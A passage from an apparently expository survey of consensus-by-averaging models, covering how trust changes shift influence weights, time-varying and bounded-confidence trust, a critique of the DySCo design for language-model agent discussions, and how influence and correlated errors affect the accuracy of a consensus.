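Drone 1 can make w1 win by being stubborn only if it starts before the first round.

Losing consensus also matters less when it happens late. If drones 1 and 2 both stop listening after five rounds, their scores for w1 will always differ by 0.02, so the drones will never reach consensus, but all four would still choose w3.

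### An exact formula for the shift

In 1968 the mathematician Paul Schweitzer found a formula for the difference between the old and new influence weights. Hunter, in *Stationary Distributions and Mean First Passage Times of Perturbed Markov Chains*, derives it along with several relatives. Since π = πV and π′ = π′V′,

(π′ − π)(I − V) = π′ − π′V = π′(V′ − V),

where I is the identity matrix. We can't divide by I − V, because it has no inverse: it turns any set of equal views into zeros. But we can add a term that repairs this. Write **1** for a column of ones, so that **1**π is the matrix with π in every row. The entries of π and π′ both sum to 1, so (π′ − π)**1** = 0, and adding **1**π to I − V leaves the left side unchanged. The new matrix does have an inverse, Z = (I − V + **1**π)^-1, so

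π′ − π = π′(V′ − V)Z.

This is exact for changes of any size. V and V′ must each have a single closed group, but the groups can differ (Seneta, 1988, *Perturbation of the Stationary Distribution Measured by Ergodicity Coefficients*).

The unknown π′ also appears on the right. That is easy to deal with if only one agent, i, changes its row. Let d be the new row minus the old one. Then π′(V′ − V) is just π′_i d, and solving for π′_i gives

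π′_i = π_i / (1 − (dZ)_i).

For change (a), (dZ)_1 is −0.0926, so drone 1's new influence is 0.5/1.0926 = 0.458. The formula also explains why drone 4, whose influence is zero, can redistribute its trust without affecting the result, unless it trusts only itself. Then the denominator is zero too, because drone 4 has become a second closed group.

Z has a concrete meaning when V leads to consensus. For each agent j, take the difference between its view and the old consensus in every round of the original averaging, and add up these differences to get a total D_j. If agent i moves a weight δ from itself to agent j at the start, the consensus changes by

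π′_i × δ × (D_j − D_i).

Under the old matrix, drone 1's score for w1 exceeds the consensus by 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and so on, which sums to 0.41. Drone 4's score is below the consensus by 0.20, 0.08, 0.03 and so on, so its differences sum to −0.33. Change (a) therefore moves w1's consensus score by 0.458 × 0.05 × (−0.33 − 0.41) = −0.017, from 0.200 to 0.183.

For w3, both totals are −0.26, so its score doesn't change. Drone 4's score for w3 starts at only 0.1 but rises above the consensus after one round, while drone 1's approaches the consensus slowly from below. So w3 wins with 0.43 no matter how much self-trust drone 1 shifts to drone 4.

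Förster and colleagues prove that, within a closed group, an agent that receives more trust always gains influence, and that the agent giving the trust can gain too. In their example, three agents have the rows (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). Suppose agent 3 gives half of its trust to agent 1 and halves its old weights, so that its row becomes (0.7, 0.25, 0.05). Agent 1's influence rises from 0.383 to 0.437, and agent 3's rises from 0.213 to 0.230. Agent 3 gains because it has moved some of its trust from agent 2, which gives agent 3 no weight, to agent 1, which gives agent 3 a weight of 0.5. Some of the influence it gives agent 1 therefore comes back to it.

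### Bounds on the shift

Often we know V and roughly how much it might change, but not V′ itself. We can then use Seneta's bound, which depends only on the size of the change and the smallest overlap between two rows of V, which is α = 0.45 for the drones. If r is the largest total of absolute changes in any one row, the absolute changes in influence add up to at most r/α. This is because Z adds up the effects of the change over all rounds and, as with the shrinking gap, each round leaves at most 1 − α of the previous round's effect. The sum of 1, 1 − α, (1 − α)² and so on is 1/α.

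In change (a), r is 0.10, so the bound is 0.22, while the actual total is 0.085. In change (b), the bound is 1.11 and the actual total is 1.00.

*On Optimal Condition Numbers For Markov Chains* (Kirkland, Neumann and Sze, 2008) lists eight bounds of this type, including Schweitzer's and two by Seneta. They differ in the constant that multiplies r and in whether they limit the total change or the largest single change. For the total change, Kirkland and colleagues prove that the smallest possible constant is half the largest distance between two rows of Z, measured as the sum of absolute differences. For drones 1, 2 and 3, this constant is 2.22, the same as 1/α, so Seneta's simpler bound can't be improved.

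Some changes in trust reach this bound. If every drone moves 0.05 of its trust from drone 1 to drone 2, drone 1's influence falls from 0.500 to 0.389 and drone 2's rises from 0.333 to 0.444. Each shifts by 0.111, which is 2.22 times the change in trust. Kirkland and colleagues also show that in a strongly connected network of n agents, the constant in the bound is never below (n − 1)/n, so no trust matrix keeps the influence weights fixed under every change in trust.

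Bounds like these can be much too loose when one agent in a large group changes its row. In *Robustness of large-scale stochastic matrices to localized perturbations*, Como and Fagnani (2013) consider n agents who all give everyone equal weight, until one of them keeps 1 − a of its trust for itself and divides the rest equally among the others. That agent's influence becomes 1/(1 + na). With 1,000 agents and a = 0.1, it rises from 0.001 to just under 0.01. Seneta's bound allows a total change in influence of 1.8, summed over all agents, which is about a hundred times the actual 0.018. The exact formula multiplies the change in the row by the agent's new influence, about 0.01 here, while the bound has to hold even when that influence is close to 1.

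Como and Fagnani's own bound takes this into account. It is small if the group's views converge quickly compared with the average length of the other agents' chains of trust to the changed agents, and if the changed agents still give the others enough weight. The second condition is necessary because the agent in the example gets half of all the influence if it keeps 0.999 of its trust for itself.

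### Groups joined by weak links

Suppose two agents each put a weight of 0.01 on the other and the remaining 0.99 on themselves. Each agent's influence is proportional to the weight it receives from the other, so the two have equal influence. If agent 2 raises its weight on agent 1 from 0.01 to 0.03, agent 1's influence rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and agent 2's falls to 0.25. If they had started with weights of 0.30 on each other, the same 0.02 increase would have changed their influence to about 0.52 and 0.48.

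Weak links also slow agreement, and this slowness is connected to the sensitivity of the influence weights. The second eigenvalue of the original matrix is 0.98. In *Sensitivity of the Stationary Distribution of a Markov Chain*, Meyer (1994) calls it well known that a second eigenvalue close to 1 makes some of the influence weights sensitive in a chain of moderate size. He also uses the eigenvalues to give upper and lower bounds on this sensitivity.

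According to *On the Sensitivity of Nearly Uncoupled Markov Chains* (1990), weakly linked groups are "quite sensitive" to small changes, but the resulting shift is not arbitrary. Two pairs of agents show how it can be limited:

| | Weight on agent 1 | Weight on agent 2 | Weight on agent 3 | Weight on agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
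| Agent 3 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| Agent 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The influence weights of agents 1 to 4 are 1/3, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/6. If agent 3 moves 0.02 of its trust from itself to agent 1, they become 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and 1/12. The combined share of agents 1 and 2 rises from 50% to 75%, but agent 1 still has twice the influence of agent 2, and agent 3 twice that of agent 4. By contrast, if agent 2 moves 0.02 of its trust from itself to agent 1, each agent's influence changes by less than one percentage point.

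A single constant for the whole matrix hides this difference between entries. *Sharp entrywise perturbation bounds for Markov chains* (Thiede, Van Koten and Weare, 2014) therefore gives a separate sensitivity for each entry. Calculating these sensitivities takes about as much work as calculating the influence weights, and each is at most twice the smallest value that gives a valid bound. One use is to find which of many tiny weights can safely be set to zero.

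When agent 3 revised its trust, the influence of each of the four agents changed by half of its old value. More generally, Ipsen and Meyer (1994) prove in *Uniform Stability of Markov Chains* that if small changes of trust in a strongly connected network can shift even one agent's influence by a large amount, then every agent's influence is sensitive relative to its size, though not necessarily to the same change.

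Errors in the weights do less harm if they are proportional to the weights. Barlow, in *Perturbation results for nearly uncoupled Markov chains with applications to iterative methods*, finds that weakly linked groups look very sensitive under the standard theory but are usually well behaved under a theory that accounts for the structure of the changes. A simple bound shows why proportional errors have a limited effect. Each influence weight is a sum of products of n − 1 weights between different agents, divided by the total of all such sums. If no link appears or disappears and each of these weights changes by at most a factor f, each influence weight changes by at most a factor f^(2(n−1)). For the four agents, errors of 1% in the weights can therefore change an agent's influence by about 6% at most, however weak the links between the pairs.

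(Thiede and colleagues cite a similar bound with the exponent n, which is too small. Let three agents stand in a line, each giving its neighbours 0.1 in the direction of agent 3 and 0.001 in the direction of agent 1. Halving the first kind of weight and doubling the second multiplies agent 1's influence by 15.5, which is more than 2³ = 8 but less than 2⁴ = 16.)

An agent that connects two groups can greatly change the consensus even if its own influence is small. In another of Como and Fagnani's examples, two groups of 100 agents are connected only through one further agent. Each group member divides its trust equally among the other members of its group and the connecting agent, and the connecting agent trusts all 200 members equally. The connecting agent has about 1% of the influence, and each group has 49.5%. By misreporting its starting view within the existing range, the connecting agent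 could move the consensus by at most 1% of that range. If it instead gives three quarters of its trust to one group and a quarter to the other, the favoured group's influence rises to 74%.

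## Trust that changes while the agents are still talking

When trust changes in every round, each round has its own matrix. If V(t) is the matrix for round t, the views after t rounds are

x(t) = V(t) V(t−1) … V(2) V(1) x(0).

The agents reach consensus from every starting point if the rows of this product approach one common row, which gives the influence of each starting view. That row depends on all the matrices and their order, so no equation as simple as πV = π determines it. The agents can also fail to reach consensus even if each matrix would produce it when used at every step.

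### Good matrices in a bad order

Three agents start at 10, 12 and 16 m. In odd rounds, agent 1 keeps its view, agent 2 copies agent 1, and agent 3 copies agent 2. In even rounds, agent 1 copies agent 2, agent 2 copies agent 3, and agent 3 keeps its view. If the agents used only the odd pattern, all three would hold 10 m after two rounds. With only the even pattern, all three would hold 16 m after two rounds. If they alternate, they never agree:

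| Round | Agent 1 (m) | Agent 2 (m) | Agent 3 (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| 2 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| 4 | 10 | 12 | 12 |

In every even round, agent 1 holds the view that agent 2 held one round earlier and that agent 1 itself held two rounds earlier. Agent 2 holds the view that agent 3 held one round earlier and that agent 2 itself held two rounds earlier. These views never pass through the same agent at the same time, so two different views survive forever.

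Blondel and Olshevsky (2012), in *How to decide consensus?*, prove that some sequence of matrices from a finite set of trust matrices prevents consensus exactly when two such lines, each of which may run through several agents at once, can return to where they began without ever meeting. They give a pair of five-agent matrices whose rows and columns all sum to 1. Either matrix alone brings the agents to the plain average, but when the two alternate, agents 1, 2 and 5 pass two of the starting values back and forth, and the group never agrees. If the matrices are symmetric, meaning that any two agents trust each other equally, and each leads to consensus alone, then so does any sequence of them.

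### How hard it is to check a set of matrices

Blondel and Olshevsky also show that a computer can always decide whether a finite set of matrices guarantees consensus, whatever order they are applied in. If two lines of descent can avoid each other, they can do so in a cycle of at most 3^n − 2^(n+1) + 1 rounds, where n is the number of agents, so there are finitely many cases to check. The limit is 50 rounds for four agents and about 3.5 billion for twenty.

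Unless P = NP, no method can quickly decide in every case whether some order of the matrices prevents consensus, even when there are only two matrices. Blondel and Olshevsky prove this by translating 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, into this question. A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions on yes-or-no variables, each involving three of them, and the problem is to decide whether some assignment meets them all. The proof builds two matrices from the formula. Using the first matrix in a given round means setting a variable to "no", and using the second means setting it to "yes". An order that prevents consensus exists exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula.

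*Efficient Algorithms for the Consensus Decision Problem* (Chevalier, Hendrickx and Jungers, 2014) gives a faster test, although the test's running time still grows exponentially. The test records only which agents hold the highest view, which hold the lowest, and which are in between. As long as the gap between the highest and lowest views has not shrunk, this pattern and the next matrix determine the next pattern. Four agents have 50 possible patterns, or 25 if a pattern and its mirror image count as one. If the agents can avoid consensus, they can return to an earlier pattern or its mirror image within 25 rounds, with the gap as wide as before.

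The problem is easier for two matrices when listening always goes both ways. Blondel and Olshevsky proved that it is hard for three such matrices and expected the same for two, but Chevalier and colleagues proved that a polynomial-time method exists for two.

### Trust that fades

Agents can also fail to agree because they stop listening too quickly. Suppose two agents start at 10 m and 16 m and give each other a weight of 1/(2(t+1)²) in round t, starting from t = 1. Each round multiplies the gap by 1 − 1/(t+1)². After T rounds, the remaining share of the gap is

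(3/4) × (8/9) × (15/16) × … × (1 − 1/(T+1)²) = (T+2) / (2(T+1)),

which approaches one half. The agents end at 11.5 m and 14.5 m. They never stop listening completely, and any one of their matrices would lead to consensus if they kept using it.

If the weight is 1/(2(t+1)), the share of the gap left after T rounds is 1/(T+1), so the agents do agree, though slowly. By the overlap bound for a single matrix, round t leaves at most 1 − α(t) of the gap, so the gap is sure to vanish if the smallest overlaps α(t) add up to infinity, as they do here. For the first rule they add up to only 0.64. Chatterjee and Seneta derived conditions of this kind in 1977, when they extended DeGroot's model to changing weights.

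Old messages can prevent consensus, just as fading trust can. *Convergence in Multiagent Coordination, Consensus, and Flocking* (Blondel, Hendrickx and colleagues, 2005) gives an example in which two agents always give each other a weight of one half, but each uses the last message it received. If messages arrive every round, both agents hold 13 m after one round. If each agent instead averages its view with the same old message for k rounds, it covers all but 1/2^k of the distance to the other's old view. The two almost swap views, and the gap between them is multiplied by only 1 − 2/2^k. If they wait two rounds for the first new message, then three, then four and so on, the gap at the time each message arrives never falls below about 29% of its original size.

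### Conditions that guarantee agreement

The standard theorems rule out these failures with three conditions. In these conditions, α is a positive constant and B is a fixed number of rounds.

| Condition | Failure it excludes |
|---|---|
| Every agent gives itself a weight of at least α in every round | Agents that pass views around without mixing them |
| Every other positive weight is also at least α | Trust that fades to nothing |
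| The links from any B consecutive rounds, taken together, form a network with a single closed group | Ever longer waits for information |

Together they guarantee consensus, even if the agents are never all connected in a single round. Jadbabaie, Lin and Morse proved a version in 2003 for agents that have two-way links and take the plain mean of their own view and their neighbours'. Luc Moreau's 2005 theorem allows one-way links and also covers many non-linear rules.

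The alternating example violates only the first condition. Its positive weights are all 1, and the links from any two consecutive rounds connect everyone. If every agent that would copy another completely instead keeps a weight of 0.1 on its own estimate, the agents converge to about 11.2 m. In the long run, the gap shrinks by 17% every two rounds.

*Convergence to consensus in multiagent systems and the lengths of inter-communication intervals* (Lorenz, 2011) restates, in slightly changed form, a counterexample by Moreau that shows why the third condition needs a fixed B. Agent 1 starts at 10 m, and agents 2 and 3 start at 16 m. Agent 2 first spends s rounds averaging its view with agent 1's while agent 1 doesn't listen, and then the two average with each other once. Agent 2 then does the same with agent 3, which completes one cycle. The number s is 1 in the first cycle and increases by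 1 with each new cycle. By the time agent 1 listens, agent 2 has nearly adopted agent 1's view and has little new to pass on. Each cycle multiplies the gap between agents 1 and 3 by (1 − 1/2^(s+1))². These factors approach 1 so quickly that the gap never falls below about 2 m, a third of its initial size.

Lorenz proves that the waits may grow without limit if they grow slowly enough, for example with the logarithm of the number of cycles. Blondel and colleagues show that the waits need no limit if listening is always mutual, meaning that whenever agent i listens to j, j listens to i in the same round. While two parts of a group wait to hear from each other, neither can then drift towards the other's views the way agent 2 does in Moreau's example. *Consensus of Multiagent Systems Under Communication Failure* (Bentaibi, Caravenna and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general condition for links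 that fail and recover, which includes Moreau's as a special case.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary for agreement. For example, if every drone at the roundabout gives drone 1 a weight of at least 0.2 in every round, the gap between the highest and lowest estimates shrinks by at least a fifth each round, however the other weights change.

### Trusting only close views

In the model that Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause published in 2002, the agents' views determine who trusts whom, whereas the changes in trust described so far did not depend on those views. Each agent updates its view to the unweighted mean of all views within a fixed distance of its own, including its own, and ignores the rest. Researchers call this bounded confidence.

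Suppose six agents hold 10, 11, 12, 14, 15 and 16 m and listen to views up to 2 m away. The agents at 12 m and 14 m listen to each other, so the trust network is connected. If the agents kept these links and weights, they would all agree on 13 m. But after one round they hold 11, 11, 11.75, 14.25, 15 and 15 m. The two middle agents are now 2.5 m apart, so they stop listening to each other. After the second round, three agents hold 11.25 m, three hold 14.75 m, and their views stop changing. With a 3 m limit from the start, all six would hold exactly 13 m after three rounds.

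The first two standard conditions always hold in this model, since each agent listens to itself and no positive weight is below 1/n. Listening is also mutual if all agents use the same cutoff distance. But the agents can become disconnected, and the averaging itself can cause this, because agents in the middle move towards their own side, where more of the views they average lie.

Eger (2013) reviews several related models in *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds in an endogenous opinion dynamics*. Deffuant and colleagues let two randomly chosen agents meet in each round instead of updating everyone at once. In a model by Pan, trust varies gradually with the distance between views and has no cut-off, and the agents typically reach consensus.

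### Trusting those who were right before

A cut-off based on similarity ignores whether a view is true. Eger's own model bases trust on past accuracy. The agents discuss a series of topics and keep their trust fixed during each one. After they have finished a topic, they learn the true answer. Every agent then adds a fixed amount of trust to each agent whose view was within a certain distance of the truth, and rescales its row to sum to 1. (In some versions, the amount is smaller if many agents were right.)

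This makes consensus almost unavoidable. After any agent has been close to the truth once, every agent gives it some weight, so its column has no zeros. Rescaling keeps those weights positive, so the agents agree on every later topic.

The agents may agree for a poor reason, however. Suppose each agent initially trusts only itself, and only agent 2 gets close to the truth on the first topic. The others then give agent 2 some weight, while agent 2 still trusts only itself. On the second topic, all the agents therefore converge to agent 2's starting view, even if its first success was luck.

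Over many topics, luck matters less. If the agents reward accurate starting views, each agent's influence becomes proportional to how often its starting view has been close to the truth. Eger compares this rule with the best weights for 60 agents whose errors have variance 1 and 40 whose errors have variance 2. The best weights give the first group 75% of the influence. The rule gives it between 60% and 68%, depending on how close a view must be to count. Even when that distance is small, the group's share stays below 75% because an agent's chance of being close enough is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of its errors, whereas the best weight is inversely proportional to the variance.

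If all the agents' errors are independent and average out to zero, the consensus approaches the truth as the numbers of agents and topics grow. Biased agents can prevent this, because they may still be close to the truth often enough to gain trust. Suppose half of a large group of drones is unbiased, with errors that have a standard deviation of 4 m, and the other half overestimates by 1 m on average, with a standard deviation of 1 m. If drones gain trust only when their estimates are very close to the truth, the biased drones do so about 2.4 times as often and end up with 71% of the influence. The consensus is then about 0.7 m too high, however many drones take part. If the group had listened only to the unbiased drones, their errors would have cancelled out, but the rule can't detect this because it scores each agent separately.

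Eger thinks unbiased starting views are generally implausible. He put 16 questions about facts such as the population density of Beijing to more than 100 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The median answer was within 10% of the truth for only eight of the questions.

### Paying for another agent's trust

Agents may also try to change trust in their own favour. In the model of Förster and colleagues, one randomly chosen agent in each round may exert effort to gain the trust of one other agent. An effort of a gives it a share a/(1 + a) of the other's trust. All agents then average with the new weights, which stay in force until an agent changes them again. In the paper's examples, an agent wants the others' next views to be close to its current one, and exerting effort lowers its utility by a fixed amount plus an amount that rises with the square of the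 effort.

In their example, the agents start with views of 10, 5 and −5, and agent 1 buys 72% of agent 3's trust, which would bring the group to a consensus of 8.33. After that round, the views are 9, 7 and 5.76. If agent 3 has the next turn, it buys 43% of agent 1's trust, which moves the consensus to 7.67. If another agent has the next turn, agent 3 never finds it worthwhile to respond, because the views are too close together by the time its turn comes.

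The same effect ends persuasion in the general case. Once all the agents are in a single aperiodic closed group, their views draw together until the gain from moving another agent's view is smaller than the fixed cost of persuasion. The trust matrix then stops changing, and the agents reach consensus. This argument assumes that agents care only about views. An agent that valued being trusted for its own sake could keep persuading others.

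Persuasion can make the consensus more accurate. In another example, three agents start at 10, 5 and 1, and the true value is their mean, 5.33. Without persuasion they agree on 3.88, because the agent that starts at 10 has only 12% of the influence. That agent has the most to gain from persuasion, and the expected consensus with persuasion is 4.53. Förster and colleagues prove that a small effort helps if it shifts influence from agents who have more than an equal share to those who have less. If one agent can persuade others very easily, it can gain so much influence that the consensus becomes less accurate.

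### DySCo, a design for language-model agents

*Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (Gou and Liu, 2026) uses changing trust to reduce the number of messages language models exchange in a discussion. If six agents all read each other's messages, they exchange 30 messages per round. In the paper's system, DySCo, each agent reads at most k messages per round.

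Every agent first answers the question alone, giving its reasoning and a confidence between 0 and 1. Each receiver then scores every possible sender. The score rises with the sender's trust, its confidence, its relevance to the task and its disagreement with the receiver, and falls with the cost of its message. The k senders with the highest scores each write a critique of at most 120 words, and the receiver decides whether to revise its answer. The discussion stops early once little disagreement remains. A vote weighted by trust and confidence determines the final answer.

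After each round, agent i's trust T_i changes to

λT_i + (1 − λ)(ρV_i + (1 − ρ)A_i).

Here V_i is a verifier's score for the agent's reasoning, A_i is the agent's agreement with the majority, and λ and ρ are numbers between 0 and 1. The verifier can be another language model or a program that checks the answer. Unlike a trust matrix, this formula gives each agent one trust level that all receivers share. The receiver only sees this number next to the agent's critique, with an instruction to give more consideration to agents with higher trust, so the number isn't used as a weight in an average.

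#### The stability proposition

Gou and Liu represent each agent's answer as a set of confidences in the possible answers and treat each round as weighted averaging plus an error. According to their proposition, the agents' confidences converge in expectation to a common neighbourhood if the links from any B consecutive rounds together let every agent reach every other, positive weights have a fixed lower limit, and the errors are bounded and average zero.

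The proposition omits the condition of lasting self-trust and is false without it. The alternating example meets all the stated conditions, with B = 2, weights of 1 and no errors, yet its agents never agree. The two agents who swap views forever also meet the conditions and never agree.

This omission matters because of how DySCo chooses senders. Suppose six agents split four to two on a yes-or-no question, with k = 2 and everything else equal. Disagreement raises a sender's score, so each agent reads two agents from the other camp. If the agents adopted what they read, the camps would swap answers every round. The proposition becomes correct if every agent must also keep a minimum weight on its own answer. DySCo's instruction to revise only for a good reason may have this effect in practice.

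Gou and Liu say that real language models don't update linearly and that the proposition is only an abstract interpretation. They also warn that with too few links the agents may form separate clusters, and suggest occasionally adding random links between clusters.

#### Results

The main experiment used six agents, with k = 2 and at most three rounds. The agents ran OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model far weaker than those of 2026. The experiment covered 300 questions from each of three datasets: GSM8K (school mathematics), LogiQA (logic) and StrategyQA (common sense).

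| Method | GSM8K (%) | LogiQA (%) | StrategyQA (%) | Tokens per GSM8K question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.3 | 68.1 | 75.6 | 400 |
| Vote among six separate answers | 78.5 | 72.4 | 80.2 | 2,500 |
| Everyone reads everyone | 82.0 | 76.8 | 83.5 | 14,800 |
| Fixed ring | 80.1 | 74.3 | 82.0 | 4,200 |
| Random senders | 80.5 | 74.5 | 81.8 | 4,200 |
| Most trusted senders | 81.8 | 75.6 | 83.1 | 4,200 |
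| DySCo | 84.3 | 78.5 | 85.4 | 4,500 |

DySCo saves about 70% of the tokens that full discussion uses. The gain in accuracy is smaller. On GSM8K it is 2.3 percentage points, or about seven questions out of 300, although DySCo also leads on the other two datasets. Choosing senders by trust alone beat choosing them at random by about one point but did slightly worse than full discussion. Accuracy on GSM8K fell to 81.5% when Gou and Liu removed trust from DySCo, and to 82.1% when they removed the preference for disagreement, so both parts seem to contribute. Some of the advantage may come from the verifier, which gives DySCo information that the simpler methods don't have.

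With twelve agents, DySCo reached 86.8% on GSM8K using 10,500 tokens, while full discussion reached 81.8% using 58,400. Gou and Liu say that DySCo's communication grows linearly. But in this test they raised k to about a third of the number of agents, so the maximum number of messages still grows with the square of the group's size. It would grow linearly only if k stayed fixed.

### Rewarding agreement with the majority

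The term A_i in DySCo's trust update makes sense if the agents answer independently and are usually right, because an agent that often agrees with the majority is then probably reliable. After the first round, though, the agents have read each other's messages. An agent that gives in to the majority gains trust, and that added trust makes the majority look more reliable. Agents that run the same model may also make the same mistakes from the start.

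Suppose four of six agents give the same wrong answer and the other two are right. If no agent changes its answer and the verifier's scores stay the same, each agent's trust approaches ρV_i + (1 − ρ)A_i. If ρ = 0.5, the verifier scores every agent 0.5, and A_i is 1 for the majority and 0 for the minority, trust approaches 0.75 for the majority and 0.25 for the minority. If all six agents are equally confident, the wrong answer's share of the vote rises from 67% toward 86%, even though no agent has produced new evidence.

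A good verifier can correct this. A minority agent ends up with more trust than a majority agent only if its verifier score is more than (1 − ρ)/ρ higher. With ρ = 0.8, a lead of more than 0.25 is enough. With ρ = 0.5, the lead would have to exceed 1, which is impossible if scores run from 0 to 1. The right value of ρ therefore depends on how good the verifier is, but an unreliable verifier doesn't justify relying more on a majority that may share its mistakes.

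DySCo's preference for disagreement partly protects the minority. In Gou and Liu's default settings, disagreement adds 0.25 to a sender's score, while a 0.5 difference in trust changes it by only 0.15. The majority would therefore still read the minority's critiques. But agents are instructed to treat low-trust agents' messages as counterexamples that still need checking, and each minority vote counts only a third as much as a majority vote.

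Gou and Liu acknowledge that trust can concentrate on agents that were right by accident or sounded confident early on, which can hide minority reasoning. They suggest sometimes choosing senders at random, and adding human review or outside verification where dissent matters. Their experiments do not isolate the effect of the majority term, because the version without trust also removes the verifier's influence on trust. A direct test would set ρ to 1 and compare the results on questions where most agents start out wrong.

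## Whether the agreed description is accurate

The likely error in a consensus depends on the agents' influence weights and the errors in their starting views.

Suppose the true distance is μ and agent i first reads μ + e_i. Its error e_i averages zero over many readings and has variance σ_i², and different agents' errors are independent. Since the influence weights sum to 1, the consensus is μ plus the weighted sum of the errors, π_1e_1 + … + π_ne_n. If we square this sum and take the average, the products of different agents' errors vanish, which leaves

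error variance = π_1²σ_1² + … + π_n²σ_n².

Moving a small share δ of influence from agent j to agent i changes the variance by about 2δ(π_iσ_i² − π_jσ_j²). Some such move reduces the variance unless π_iσ_i² is the same for every agent, so the variance is smallest when influence is proportional to 1/σ_i².

If the four drones have equal error variances σ², the variance of the agreed value is lowest, at σ²/4, when each has a quarter of the influence. Their actual weights give a variance of (1/4 + 1/9 + 1/36)σ² = 0.39σ². Since 1/0.39 is about 2.6, the agreed value is only as accurate as the equally weighted average of about 2.6 independent observers.

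A drone whose view is blocked will probably have larger errors than the others. Suppose the errors have standard deviations of 1 m for drones 1 and 2, 2 m for drone 3 and 10 m for drone 4. The consensus then has a standard deviation of 0.69 m, compared with 0.67 m for the best possible weights and 2.6 m for equal weights. But if the agents place more trust in a less accurate agent, the consensus can be worse than a single agent's estimate. In the two-agent distance example, if agent 1's standard deviation is 3 m and agent 2's is 1 m, the consensus has a standard deviation of 2.0 m, twice that of agent 2 alone.

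The weights don't have to be exact. *Opinion Aggregation and Individual Expertise* (Martini and Sprenger, 2015) describes a result by Klein and Sprenger for independent, unbiased agents. If every agent's weight lies between an equal share and the weight that would minimize the variance of the average, the weighted average is at least as accurate as the unweighted one, even if some less reliable agents get more weight than more reliable ones. This is because using weights π_i instead of the best weights π_i* adds the sum of σ_i²(π_i − π_i*)² to the smallest possible variance, where σ_i² is the variance of agent i's error. No term in that sum is larger than it would be with equal weights.

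### When a larger group becomes accurate

Golub and Jackson consider a sequence of ever larger groups, each of which reaches consensus. The starting views are independent and unbiased, stay within a fixed range, and have variances no smaller than some positive minimum. Golub and Jackson prove that the consensus approaches the truth as the group grows if and only if the largest influence weight approaches zero.

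Both directions follow from the variance formula. If every agent's variance is at most s², the error variance is at most s² times the largest influence weight, because each π_i² is at most π_i times that weight and the π_i sum to 1. If some agent always has an influence weight of at least p, however many agents there are, its error alone adds at least p² times the minimum variance to the error variance.

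Suppose every agent divides its trust equally between itself and one central agent, and the central agent trusts everyone equally. The central agent's influence approaches 1/3 as the group grows, so the standard deviation of the consensus never falls below a third of the central agent's own. A small subgroup also keeps its influence as the whole group grows if everyone else gives it a fixed share of their trust. If each outsider gives at least 10% of its trust to a subgroup of five, the five together have at least 1/11 of the influence, and at least one of them has 1.8% or more.

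A dominant agent can be harder to spot. The distance example can be extended from two agents to a long line, in which each agent gives a weight of 0.4 to the neighbour before it, 0.2 to the neighbour after it and the rest to itself. Influence halves with each step along the line, so agent 1 has about half of the total, although only one other agent listens to it. The consensus of a thousand equally accurate agents is then only as accurate as the average of three independent observations. Golub and Jackson trace such failures to groups that receive far more attention than they give, and to small groups that give too little attention to the rest.

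Fast agreement does not imply accuracy. If every agent copies the same one, they agree after a single round and are exactly as accurate as that agent. Two large camps joined by weak but symmetric links may need hundreds of rounds to agree, but all their members have equal influence on the result.

The theorem also assumes that every agent starts with an observation. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) drops this assumption. The network then divides into territories, each made up of the agents nearest to one informed agent, and an informed agent's weight is essentially its territory's share of all the links. If two drones have seen the crossing and one is the nearest source for 90 of 100 equally connected drones, that drone gets about 90% of the influence. So when some agents have no observation, the consensus can reflect only a fraction of the observations available, even in a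 network that would pool them well if every agent had one.

### Shared errors and bias

Independence matters more than the number of agents. If all agents have variance σ² and every two agents' errors have correlation ρ, the error variance of the consensus is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)(π_1² + … + π_n²)).

With ρ = 0.2, the four drones are equivalent to about two independent observers instead of 2.6, and no group, however large, is equivalent to more than five. Correlated errors are an obvious concern when agents run the same language model.

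Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that all the agents share. If every camera overstates distances by 1 m, so does the consensus, whatever the trust matrix. If the biases differ, the bias of the consensus is their influence-weighted average. Martini and Sprenger give the example of an environmentalist and a company employee who estimate the damage a development would do to a habitat. Both may be honest and have the same information, but their estimates will probably lean in different directions. Weighting by accuracy still beats plain averaging in such cases if the weighted bias is no larger than the average bias.

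A similar proviso applies when errors are correlated, namely that the more accurate agents must be no more correlated with the others than the less accurate ones are. This condition is easy to violate. Suppose two drones run the same software and make identical errors with a standard deviation of 1 m, while a third makes independent errors with a standard deviation of 1.2 m. Weights proportional to 1/σ_i² give an error variance of 0.65 m², but equal weights give 0.60 m². The best weights treat the first two drones as a single observer and give 0.59 m². Records of each drone's separate accuracy can't be used to detect this problem, because it comes from the correlation between the drones' errors.

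### Counting the same report twice

Golub and Jackson note that the first round of averaging can be fully rational. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, a Bayesian agent with no other information weights each reading in proportion to 1/σ_i². But from the second round on, agents treat readings they have already heard as new evidence. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, call this failure to allow for repetition "persuasion bias". This bias gives well-connected agents influence that their accuracy doesn't justify.

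*An experimental study of persuasion bias and social influence in networks* (Brandts, Giritligil and Weber, 2015) works through a case with four equally accurate agents, each of which takes the simple average of its own view and the views it hears.

| Agent | Listens to | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 38% |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | 7% |
| 3 | 1, 2 and 4 | 19% |
| 4 | 1 and 3 | 36% |

Agents 3 and 4 each have two listeners, but agent 4 has nearly twice the influence because one of its listeners is agent 1, which every agent hears. Agent 3 hears all four readings in the first round and takes their plain mean, which is the best estimate anyone could make. Every later round that moves agent 3 towards the consensus makes it less accurate on average, because the consensus is only as accurate as the mean of 3.2 independent readings.

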